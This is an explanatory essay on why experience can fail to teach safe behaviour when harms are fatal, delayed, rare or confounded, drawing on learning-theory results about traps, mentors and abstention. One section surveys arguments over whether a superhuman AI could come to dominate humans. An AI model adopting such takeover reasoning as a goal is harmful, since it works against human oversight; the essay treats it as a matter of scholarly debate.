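# Delayed feedback, rare lethal hazards and confounded causes as limits on learning safe behavior in new environments

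## The question and the terms it needs

Animals, people and many computer programs ordinarily learn what is safe by trial and error, changing what they do in response to what happened before. Experience can be a poor guide, though, when mistakes do serious harm, or when their results come late or are hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Computer scientists, psychologists and epidemiologists have each studied parts of this problem, mostly under different names.

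A newcomer who finds an unknown root faces a simple form of this question. On October 5, 1992, two brothers aged 23 and 39 were looking for wild ginseng in the woods of midcoastal Maine. The younger one pulled up several plants in a swampy spot and took three bites from a root, and the older took one bite of the same root. The plant was water hemlock. Within 30 minutes, the younger man vomited and began to have convulsions, according to CDC's *Water Hemlock Poisoning*, a report by the US public health agency. He died within three hours, while his brother had seizures and delirium but survived, according to Learn Your Land's *Water Hemlock*, an article on a foraging website. The younger man's mistake gave clear evidence that the root was dangerous, but he died before he could use it.

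Hemlock acts fast, and survivors can usually tell what made them ill. A less deadly root could be harder to learn about. If it damaged the liver over ten years, a newcomer would eat it daily and have good reason to think it was safe. If it caused illness at one meal in a thousand, a newcomer who ate it once a day for a month would have a 97% chance of noticing nothing. And if the newcomer fell ill after eating the root, drinking from a strange stream and sleeping on wet ground on the same day, they couldn't tell from the illness which of the three to avoid. So people can fail to learn from experience because the first mistake kills them, or because the harm comes late, is rare, or coincides with other possible causes.

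A cleverer newcomer would presumably do better, but it is unclear how much better, and against which of the four difficulties. A *fast reasoner* is a learner with unlimited computing speed but only the observations that its environment gives it. Before taking the next bite, it can work out everything that follows from what it has seen so far. Which of the four difficulties would it still face?

### Computation and observation

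Computation is work on information that the learner already has, while observation brings in new information. Solving a sudoku puzzle takes only computation, because the page already holds everything the solution requires. A solver who thinks a thousand times faster finishes about a thousand times sooner, apart from the time spent writing. Opening a bicycle lock with an unknown four-digit code also takes observation. A fast reasoner can list all 10,000 possible codes at once, but has to try them on the lock to find the right one. However fast the reasoner thinks, trying every code at five seconds each takes nearly 14 hours, and a 95% chance of opening the lock requires allowing for up to 9,500 tries.

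Reasoning can still help with the lock. A good reasoner will think to check whether the owner used a birthday, or whether one dial is more worn around a certain digit, and such clues might cut the 10,000 possible codes to a few dozen. But each clue comes from observation or earlier knowledge, and a new lock with a random code has no such clues. If that lock also jams permanently after three wrong tries, a fast reasoner has the same three in 10,000 chance of opening it as anyone else.

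Most tasks use both budgets. An online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, compares them to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the ride to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72, making the trip 2.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast car would leave the hour in the shop. In general, if waiting for the world takes up a fraction *f* of a task's time, faster thinking can make the task at most 1/*f* times as fast, unless it also leads to a way to shorten the waiting.

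Computation can sometimes generate the observations a learner needs. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed in days what human players had learned over centuries. The forum essay *Limits to Learning* attributes this to the fact that people invented the rules of Go, so a computer that knows them can generate as many genuine games as it has time to play. Nobody knows all the rules for how eating a root affects the liver, so the roots in a simulated forest would poison people only in ways that the programmers already knew about or could derive. The computer scientist Narayanan makes a similar distinction in a set of slides on AI and work. He gives chess as an example of a task where computation limits human ability and medical research as one where knowledge does, and argues that most tasks are unlike chess.

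### Terms

A *trial* is one occasion on which the learner acts and may observe a consequence, such as one climb up a staircase. A *hazard* is a feature of the environment that harms the learner with some probability per trial, such as a loose step that trips one climber in fifty. *Sample complexity* is the number of trials a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. For the bicycle lock, it was 9,500 trials at 95% confidence.

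An *irreversible error* is a mistake that causes a loss no later action can undo. Death is the extreme case, and deleting the only copy of the family photographs is a milder one. Most mathematical work on learning assumes that such errors cannot happen. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this assumption, giving the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. A *trap* is a state that the learner cannot leave and in which it does badly for ever. The paper illustrates traps with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever, the other leads to low reward for ever, and nothing available beforehand distinguishes them. A learner that ignores an untried action may miss the high reward, but trying it may lead into the trap. Faster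 computing does not help, because the learner has no information from which to work out which action is better.

Help must therefore come from somewhere else. *Prior knowledge* is what the learner knows or assumes before its first trial in the new environment. For example, a cook in a strange kitchen already knows not to touch a glowing hotplate. A *mentor* is a source of help that already knows how to act safely there, such as a driving instructor. *Local generalization* is the assumption that an action safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, as when someone who has eaten one variety of apple bites into another without worry. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state this assumption mathematically. They describe each situation by a list of numbers, so that the distance between any two situations can be measured.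 They then assume that a learner who copies the mentor's action from one situation into another gives up at most a constant *L* times that distance in safety. As the case of the brothers in Maine shows, the distance depends heavily on how the situations are described. Water hemlock and an edible plant may be close together for a forager who goes by appearance, but far apart for a chemist.

*Regret* is the gap between what the learner achieved and what a reference policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) would have achieved. If a newcomer to a city takes 50 minutes over a drive that a local makes in 30, the regret for that day is 20 minutes. Theorists commonly ask whether average regret per trial shrinks towards zero, which here would mean that the newcomer ends up driving like a local. Some definitions, though, judge the learner only from the state it has already reached. By that standard,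 as Plaut and colleagues point out, a learner that has entered Hell counts as doing perfectly well, because all its remaining options are equally bad. They instead start the learner and the mentor in the same state and let each face the consequences of its own choices.

*Feedback delay* is the time between an action and the first observable sign of its consequence. For sunburn, it is a few hours. *Credit assignment* is working out which earlier action caused a later outcome, such as which of yesterday's meals caused this morning's bad stomach. A longer delay usually makes credit assignment harder because more actions happen in the meantime.

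A *confounder* is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two occur together without one causing the other. Rain makes people carry umbrellas and also causes car accidents, so someone who saw only the umbrellas and the accidents might blame the umbrellas. An *intervention* means setting a factor deliberately instead of observing whatever value it happens to have. Handing out umbrellas on randomly chosen dry days and finding no more accidents than usual would show that umbrellas don't cause them. Each intervention is also a trial, so it uses up part of the observation budget.

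### The debate over advanced AI

The question has become somewhat urgent because people disagree about what a machine much more intelligent than any human could do. A common argument is that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so a system more intelligent than humans would come to dominate humans, either quickly, by inventing technologies and strategies that nobody could counter, or slowly, by gathering resources. On this view, a superhuman system in an unfamiliar environment would avoid most dangers by reasoning about them.

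Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), disputes the first step. She argues that humans are powerful largely because they share and accumulate small discoveries. In her example, Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in 21st-century America, can order drinks from across the oceans. Much of what Bob enjoys was produced by the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Grace thinks a single human-level mind without that inheritance would achieve next to nothing: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Her other example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them.

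Researchers on cultural evolution hold a similar view of human history. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) attributes human brilliance more to sharing information within communities and across generations than to the raw computing power of individual brains. It notes that several people have often made the same invention independently, as with calculus and the telephone, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. It also cites research on US patents from 1880 to 1940 in which people with the same surname produced more patents when they lived in more diverse counties. Henrich's best-known case, the processing of poisonous cassava, concerns a harm that is slow to appear. *Limits to Learning* adds the example of Arctic explorers who, not knowing how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make the right clothes, starved in places where the Inuit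 lived.

These cases are good evidence that people depend on inherited know-how. They are weaker evidence about fast reasoners, because they all compare humans with other humans, whose brains run at much the same speed. Grace's argument is also limited, because it concerns systems somewhat more capable than a person, and she uses it mainly to doubt that a few of them could take over rapidly.

One answer to Grace is that a machine can learn from what Alice's successors wrote down instead of starting where Alice did. Grace mostly concedes this. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile, and better at coordinating, which might put them in a stronger position than the simple argument from intelligence implies. Her reservation is that people also inherit knowledge by copying habits and by using objects, such as factories, whose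 design embodies work that may never have been written up. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, takes this reservation further. He argues that for most tasks the written record contains commentary but no record of anyone performing the task, as if a chess program had to learn from chess journalism. A learner that extracts ten thousand times more from each observation still learns nothing if it has no relevant observations. Reed admits that his claim about what AI companies lack is partly a guess. It fits the unknown root, at least if nobody has ever eaten one, because books may describe the plant's relatives and the chemistry of known poisons but not this root's effects.

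The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues instead that thinking can substitute for much of the waiting, though it grants that very fast minds must sometimes wait for results. A good reasoner may notice that old data already contain the answer (the supplement's example is Einstein), find a quicker test, run many rough tests in parallel, or build a device that works whichever theory turns out to be true. Engineers already behave a little like this. They experiment freely with software, where failures do little damage, and think much longer before launching a space probe. The analogy is fair for mistakes that do serious damage, though space engineers start with physics that earlier generations tested thoroughly. For a newcomer, running tests in parallel should help a great deal with a rare harm, provided that someone or something expendable can be exposed to it. It helps much less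 with a harm that takes ten years to show, unless there is an early sign.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between the two camps. He borrows from economics the question of how much extra intelligence adds to a task before something else becomes the limit, as when an air force has more pilots than planes. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In biology, experiments can take months on animals and years or decades on humans, and clean data that isolate one effect from thousands of confounding processes are scarce. But he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits in the long run, for example by inventing methods that replace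 tests on live animals.

Both sides accept that some observations are unavoidable. They disagree about how many are needed and how far thought, reading and better instruments can reduce that number. The answer probably varies between environments, which is a reason to consider fatal, late, rare and confounded harms separately.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem about learning is certain given its assumptions, and it usually covers the worst case. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2024 that a learner that rarely consults its mentor can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The proof allows an adversary to choose the situations the learner meets. The result rules out a guarantee for all environments, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary forest is anywhere near that hostile. A learner might do well in most forests without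 any guarantee.

Experiments with artificial agents come closer to practice. A researcher can kill a simulated learner a million times, restart it, and count the trials each method needed. But a simulation contains only the hazards its makers put in, so researchers can use it to study how a method handles known types of danger, but not to learn how often other types occur in the real world.

Experimenters can set the delay or risk that animals or people face and compare groups, which deals with confounders better than observation does. They cannot ethically expose human volunteers to lethal risks, so they have to use losses of points or small sums of money instead, and people may well treat these differently from a risk of death.

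Historical records include real deaths and can cover generations, which no laboratory experiment on people can match. But they have no control group. Nobody can rerun a community's past without its food customs to see how many more people would have died, and the communities that chose worst may have left no records. Outbreak investigators are slightly better placed because they can compare the sick with neighbors who stayed well. However, they arrive after the exposure and have to rely on memory and whatever traces remain. Attempts to predict danger without exposure are easier to score, because a researcher can hide the known answers, compare the predictions with them, and count the errors. Those answers are known because a person or animal has already been exposed, so a good score on familiar kinds of poison may not carry over to a new one.

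## Theorems on fatal errors

### The price of allowing no mistakes

In simple cases, mathematicians can work out exactly how much harder learning becomes when mistakes are fatal. Suppose a newcomer knows that a medicinal root never does harm up to some dose and always does harm above it. The highest safe dose is a whole number of grams from 0 to 1,023, so there are 1,024 candidate rules, exactly one of which is true. Each day someone proposes a dose, and the newcomer predicts whether it is safe and then learns the right answer.

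The *halving algorithm* handles this by majority vote. Each candidate rule that fits the evidence so far predicts "safe" or "poisonous", and the newcomer goes with the more common prediction. If that prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates are eliminated. A learner with *N* candidate rules therefore makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, or ten mistakes for 1,024 candidates, no matter who picks the doses or in what order. The algorithm is still a standard tool. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses it to bound the mistakes of a learner that has already narrowed its candidates to a finite set.

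A learner can recover from ten mistakes that each cause a stomach ache, but it needs a different method when a single mistake can kill it. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) defined a model of learning called KWIK. The learner may answer "I don't know" and then be told the right answer, but a single wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes this as the case where a mistake carries an infinite loss and an abstention carries a finite one.

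Li and colleagues' simplest general method is to answer only when all the remaining candidates agree. If the learner abstains, at least two candidates disagree, so the right answer eliminates at least one of them. The learner abstains at most *N* − 1 times, and in the case of the root it may need that many. With 1,024 candidates, if the proposed doses are 1 gram, 2 grams, 3 grams and so on, and each proves safe, each answer eliminates only one candidate. The newcomer says "I don't know" 1,023 times, where the halving algorithm would have made at most 10 mistakes. With about a million candidates (2²⁰), the halving algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, while this method may abstain more than a million times.

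The gap can be even wider. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, considers a problem equivalent to finding the one deadly mushroom among 1,024 kinds. A learner that calls every kind safe makes at most one mistake, but a learner that is allowed no mistakes may have to abstain on 1,023 of them.

They also worked out how much it helps if the newcomer with the root can survive one mistake. The newcomer goes with the majority if fewer than 32 candidates dissent, and otherwise says "I don't know". Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 of the 1,024 candidates, so there can be no more than 32 abstentions before the first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and the newcomer can finish without another mistake in at most 30 further abstentions. Adjusting the threshold along the way cuts the total to about √(2*N*), or 45. This is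 the familiar puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with two eggs instead of one. Most of the abstentions therefore come from insisting on no mistakes at all, and a learner that can survive even one bad dose needs far fewer.

A fast reasoner can count the votes of any number of candidates, while an ordinary computer could not get through 2¹⁰⁰ of them. But the fast reasoner still needs the 1,023 answers in the worst case, because each one has to be observed. The model also assumes that the learner gets an answer after every abstention, whereas a newcomer alone in the woods who declines to eat a root learns nothing about it.

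### Heaven or Hell

Some problems become hopeless if nobody supplies the answers. The simplest is "Heaven or Hell", which has two actions that nothing tells apart beforehand. Imagine two worlds, one with Heaven on the left and one with Heaven on the right. They look identical before the first choice, so a learner goes left with the same probability *p* in both. It reaches Heaven with probability *p* in one world and 1 − *p* in the other, and the smaller of these is at most one half. No method therefore has a better worst case than flipping a coin, which reaches Heaven with probability one half in both worlds.

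If each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0, the learner's expected regret over *T* steps is at least (*T* − 1)/2 in one of the two worlds. This bound holds no matter how much computing the learner uses to arrive at *p*. With ten such forks in a row, any guesser would have about a one in a thousand chance of choosing correctly every time.

Maillard, Mann and colleagues note in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019) that the usual guarantees in learning theory hold only where a learner can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Kosoy observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that most methods with proven performance either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Accepting fatal mistakes works for a chess program, which can lose a million games, but not for a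 single learner in a new environment.

Most real choices offer more information or more options than this one. A newcomer at a fork can usually look for tracks or sniff the air, and can often turn back, which is a third action with a modest but safe reward. The newcomer then has to decide whether to accept never learning where the paths led.

### Exploring until something kills

Some theorists have studied learners that explore enough to eventually act almost optimally. At each step, an agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The *value* of its policy is its expected future reward, with distant rewards counting for less and the total rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between the best value available from its current position and the value of its own policy shrinks to zero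 with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. This very broad class includes environments that never repeat a state or that change their rules over time.

It was unclear for some years whether any agent could meet this standard. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, proved that one can if it does not grow more farsighted over time. Their agent, Inq, initially treats every computable environment as possible and explores more often when it expects to learn more. No real computer could run the full version, so Inq is close to an ideal fast reasoner.

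A year later, in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) made one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever. They prove that, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in such an environment will, with probability 1, either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that after some time there is never again a recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. The word would be odd for a chess program, but a person or an autopilot that has no way of destroying itself must have lost many ordinary abilities.

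The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose that it eats a certain red berry 50 times and then never again, although it keeps coming across the bush. Consider a rival world that is identical to the real one until someone eats the berry a 51st time, after which every reward is perfect forever. The agent cannot tell which world it is in, because they differ only after a berry that it never eats. In the rival world, it could always get perfect rewards by eating one more berry, but it keeps collecting less, so it fails the standard there. (This step needs the No Heaven assumption, because an agent that already had near-perfect rewards would have almost nothing to gain from the berry.) To meet the standard in every computable world, the agent has to eat the 51st berry, and the same argument then applies to the 52nd.

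If destruction remains possible, some course of action destroys the agent with at least a fixed probability ε each time, and the agent keeps trying every course of action, including that one. Its chance of surviving *n* such attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as the attempts continue.

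A dead agent can count as asymptotically optimal, as a learner in Hell can, because the definition compares it only with what is still possible from its current position. Theorists already knew that agents fall into traps when they aim for low regret, measured against the best they could have done from the start. Cohen and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement but is still fatal to the agent.

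More computing power would not help, since the theorem covers agents like Inq that have no computing limits. A less ambitious goal would help a good deal. An agent that maximizes the reward it expects, given its starting beliefs, may decide that exploring is no longer worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a doubtful action that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking it equally likely that the date will come and that it never will. Trying the doubtful action once early on is worthwhile, because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its belief that the date will never come rises to about 99%, and it does best to stick with the safe action from then on. It might miss a large reward this way, but the risk seems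 sensible. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

The theorem therefore seems less alarming for a fast reasoner than its title suggests. It applies to an agent that refuses to rule out any computable world, including one where the 51st berry brings eternal bliss, and people rule out such worlds all the time. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the fatal error takes to happen, so the agent might last a billion years. But it does show that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy in every world has no reasonable hope of surviving in a dangerous one. A learner that gives up this guarantee by ruling out some worlds has to rule them out without testing them.

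### Asking a mentor

An agent can also let someone else do the exploring, and human explorers have survived because local people did this for them. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it hands control to a mentor and watches. Otherwise it does whatever looks best given its current beliefs. They prove that Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Mentee can stop handing over control because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty. If the expected information gain from watching the mentor stayed above some fixed level forever, Mentee would gain an infinite amount of information, which is more than its initial uncertainty allows.

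Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee beat the mentor, Inq and two other exploring agents. Inq and the other two explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. So a mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it knows what to avoid. Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration, which is as safe as the mentor. When it isn't exploring, it could still walk into a trap by acting on a mistaken belief.

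Kosoy had earlier proved a regret bound for a learner with an advisor in environments with finitely many states. That learner takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the advisor take it there. The advisor must avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of picking the best one, and the learner can then outperform it. Maillard and colleagues let the learner ask to see what would happen if the mentor took over from the learner's current state. In both papers, the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. A patient learner can eventually ask about every state when there are finitely many, whereas a person or a robot outdoors practically never meets exactly the same situation twice.

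In a 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues dropped the limit on the number of situations and focused on survival. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole period. Small risks compound over long periods, so a learner that is 99.9% safe each day has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days. The learner never sees these probabilities, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns only by asking what the mentor would do.

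The usual standard for success in learning theory is too weak when errors can be fatal. A learner can meet it while making 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, provided that the rate of mistakes keeps falling. If each mistake carries a 1% chance of death, that learner has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving. Plaut and colleagues therefore require that the total gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of survival, not just the average gap per step, shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

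The proof of their first theorem, the impossibility result for learners that rarely ask, uses many tiny risks. Suppose a learner will face a million situations, each a random point on a line from 0 to 1 that is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. The risky action's chance of death rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. Because the risk changes gradually, an action that is safe at one point is nearly safe at the points next to it.

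If the learner asks 1,000 questions, it learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections. The other 9,000 sections contain about 900,000 of the situations, and the learner has to guess in these, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. No single error is likely to kill it, but together they reduce its chance of survival to roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. With a suitable number of sections, the learner's chance of survival approaches zero as the period lengthens. The situations arrive at random here, and the theorem holds even if the learner sees the whole list in advance. Unlimited computing power would not help either, because an answer about one section contains no information about the others.

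According to the second theorem, the learner succeeds if it has local generalization between similar situations and the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable when mistakes are harmless. Learnable can mean that a good learner makes at most a fixed number of mistakes, whatever cases it is given, as with the 1,024 rules about the root, where the limit is 10. If the safe dose could be any fraction of a gram, there would be no such limit, because someone could keep proposing doses ever closer to the boundary. But the boundary is still learnable if the doses come from a spread-out random distribution, since few of them will fall very close to it.

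Plaut and colleagues' algorithm takes a weighted vote among the candidate policies, which lose weight when they differ from the mentor's answers. Before following the vote, the learner checks whether the mentor has ever taken the proposed action in a similar situation, and asks the mentor if not. The vote limits how many mistakes the learner makes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. Together they make both the added risk of catastrophe and the rate of asking approach zero as the period grows. The learner needs both parts. If situations could be arbitrarily close and still differ completely in safety, it would have to make no mistakes, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even for some learnable classes.

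More computing power would matter in practice for this theorem, because the algorithm has to weigh every candidate in a list that represents the whole class. With a limit of ten forced mistakes and a million steps, the list could have about 10⁵⁴ entries, far more than any real computer could store. Whether a faster algorithm exists is an open question. A fast reasoner could run the existing one, but it would still have to ask the mentor as often as anyone else running it.

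### Irreversible worlds and the number of dimensions

A newcomer usually has to find food as well as avoid disaster. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to a learner that seeks reward in an environment with infinitely many states, where some moves are irreversible and the environment is never reset. They treat the difference between the learner's path and the mentor's as a kind of catastrophe. If the learner rarely departs from what the mentor would do, and only where the departure matters little, it visits much the same states as the mentor and collects much the same reward. They prove that regret over *T* steps is at most about *T* times the survival gap from the earlier model. Since that gap shrinks as *T* grows, the average regret per step goes to zero. The learner also becomes self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help goes to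 zero.

How quickly it does so depends on the number of dimensions, *n*, which is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds on both regret and questions grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). This is always less than *T*, but only slightly less for large *n*, as the table shows for the questions (leaving out constants).

| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
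|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With two dimensions and one step per second, the learner would take over 30,000 years to reach the 1% mark. With ten dimensions, it would never get there in practice. This is because the learner needs an example near every situation it might meet. Ten evenly spaced examples cover a line to within a tenth of its length, but the same coverage takes 100 examples in a square and ten billion in a ten-dimensional space. The learning times are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might ask less often. But an earlier result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for environments where every mistake is recoverable, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from the size of the space than from the danger.

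The paper also acknowledges other limits. Its learner has to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which amounts to always recognizing when it is in an unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to build a machine that does this reliably. Faster computation might help with recognition and would certainly help with the list of candidate policies, but it would not reduce the number of questions the algorithm asks. An initial stock of examples would reduce that number, because the learner could skip the regions the examples already cover. This may be the paper's most useful point for a machine trained on a wide range of text, provided that the text covers the environment where the machine is used.

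### Abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be far away, too expensive or nonexistent. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has no mentor but can abstain. At each step it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it learned elsewhere. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and the reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between situations. A learner that abstains doesn't find out what would have happened if it had committed.

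Liaw and Plaut first show that a learner needs caution. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, whatever the situation. Suppose that half of all situations lie at distance 2 from the familiar one, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8 and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, a learner that always commits on its first step has an infinite expected loss on that step. They prove this for every distribution with an infinite average distance. A learner that checked the distance first and did not commit in distant situations would avoid the problem.

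But caution doesn't help when every situation is far from the familiar one. Suppose a learner takes 1,000 steps, every situation is at distance 1,000, and *L* equals 1. Committing always gains 1 point in one possible world and loses 999 in another, and both worlds fit everything the learner knows. If it never commits, it forgoes 1,000 points in the good world, but committing even once loses 999 in the bad one. When the two worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is about 500 either way, or half a point per step. Running for longer doesn't improve this average if the distance grows to match. This is Heaven or Hell with a safe exit added, and a fast reasoner has the same expected regret. Liaw and Plaut advise abstaining every time in such cases.

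Their algorithm handles the cases in between. It draws a ball around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small boxes and commits in each box until the results make it nearly certain that committing there does harm, then abstains in that box permanently. The ball's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, about 7 for 1,000 steps and 14 for a million. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret goes to zero, though the bound has the same weakness in many dimensions as the mentor results. The algorithm needs only an average for each box, so faster computing would help very little.

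Two features of the model limit how well it applies to mortal learners. First, no loss is permanent in an absolute sense. As Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, any given error can be made up for over a long enough period. This is why the learner can use a wider ball when it has more steps ahead, whereas someone who may die should probably not take larger risks just because they hope to live longer. Second, abstaining carries no penalty. A driver-assistance system can return control to the driver, but a hungry newcomer who refuses every unfamiliar plant will eventually starve. If doing nothing is also dangerous, the learner has no safe fallback and must again choose between risks it can't compare.

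### How much structure the learner needs

The worst cases behind these impossibility results are usually environments where the learner can't use anything it has seen to predict what comes next. An example would be a forest where a separate coin flip had decided whether each plant was safe. Real plants inherit their chemistry from common ancestors, so one poisonous species is evidence about its relatives. The useful question is how much regularity of this kind a learner needs to be able to avoid fatal mistakes.

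Sometimes a little prior knowledge greatly reduces how many answers a learner needs to avoid errors. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one customer starts fights unless another is present. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who knew nothing of the pattern might have to say "I don't know" about each of them. An owner who knows that there is one troublemaker and one peacemaker has only 90 possible pairs to consider and never needs more than 90 answers. If harm is a weighted sum of 20 measured ingredients and there is no noise, a learner needs at most 20 answers to predict the harm of every combination without error.

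Regularity that makes learning easy when mistakes are harmless can still be too weak when they are fatal. Suppose a plant is edible only if it has every feature on an unknown list, drawn from 20 possible features. A learner that calls plants inedible when in doubt makes at most 21 mistakes, all of them harmless. A learner in the KWIK model may not make even harmless mistakes, and can need to be told the answer around a thousand times. That number doubles with every two features added. The KWIK model has a weakness as a guide to survival, because it rules out passing up a good meal as strictly as eating a deadly one. A newcomer with other things to eat can accept harmless mistakes, and is better off than the KWIK bound suggests.

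Real learners also get warnings that the mentor models leave out. Plaut and colleagues note that a person who survives food poisoning is more careful afterwards, whereas their learner gains information only by asking. If a poison causes nausea at a tenth of the lethal dose, a careful taster has something close to the spare life in the egg puzzle. Without such a warning, the taster still faces the full 1,023 abstentions.

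Local generalization depends heavily on how the learner describes its situation, as with hemlock and its edible lookalikes. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a spot of 3 millimeters on an X-ray and one of 3.1 millimeters probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimeters, a description by size alone would put a safe case next to a dangerous one, and local generalization would fail. A better description would keep them apart. Thought can help find one, and a fast reasoner could test billions of descriptions against its data. But if two descriptions fit the data equally well and classify the next root differently, the reasoner still has to ask someone or guess.

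Children face a mild version of this problem, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that parents solve it by arranging the child's surroundings so that most errors are recoverable: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." After some years, the child should know enough to judge which unfamiliar things are too dangerous to investigate. This depends on parents already knowing which errors can't be recovered from, and they learned much of that from other people.

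## Rare hazards: the arithmetic and the record of self-driving cars

### How many safe trials are enough

A learner in Heaven or Hell has no evidence before it chooses, whereas a learner facing a rare hazard gets plenty, nearly all of it reassuring. Suppose each drink from a stream kills with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of surviving *n* drinks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls with every drink, as it does for the agent that keeps trying a deadly action.

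The same formula gives the number of safe drinks needed to rule out a given risk, such as 1 in 1,000 per drink. If a newcomer accepts a 5% chance of error, the record must be long enough that a stream with that risk would produce it at most 5% of the time. This requires 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so the newcomer needs at least 2,995 safe drinks, which takes about two years and nine months at three drinks a day. If the risk really is 1 in 1,000, the newcomer has only a 5% chance of surviving the test.

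When the risk *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. This gives the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without harm, we can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/*n*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on software testing, applies the rule to a program that may fail at most once in a billion runs. Testers would need about three billion runs without a failure.

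The 95% is how often the method avoids a mistake when the risk is at the limit. It isn't the probability that this stream is safe, which also depends on how common deadly ones are. A newcomer who knows that deadly streams are very rare can reasonably stop testing much sooner.

### Two worlds with the same record

A perfectly safe stream and one that kills 1 drinker in 1,000 produce the same record until somebody dies. Any method that calls the safe stream safe after *n* drinks without a death will also call the deadly one safe whenever the drinker survives that long. A fast reasoner can't do better, because it has only the same record to reason from.

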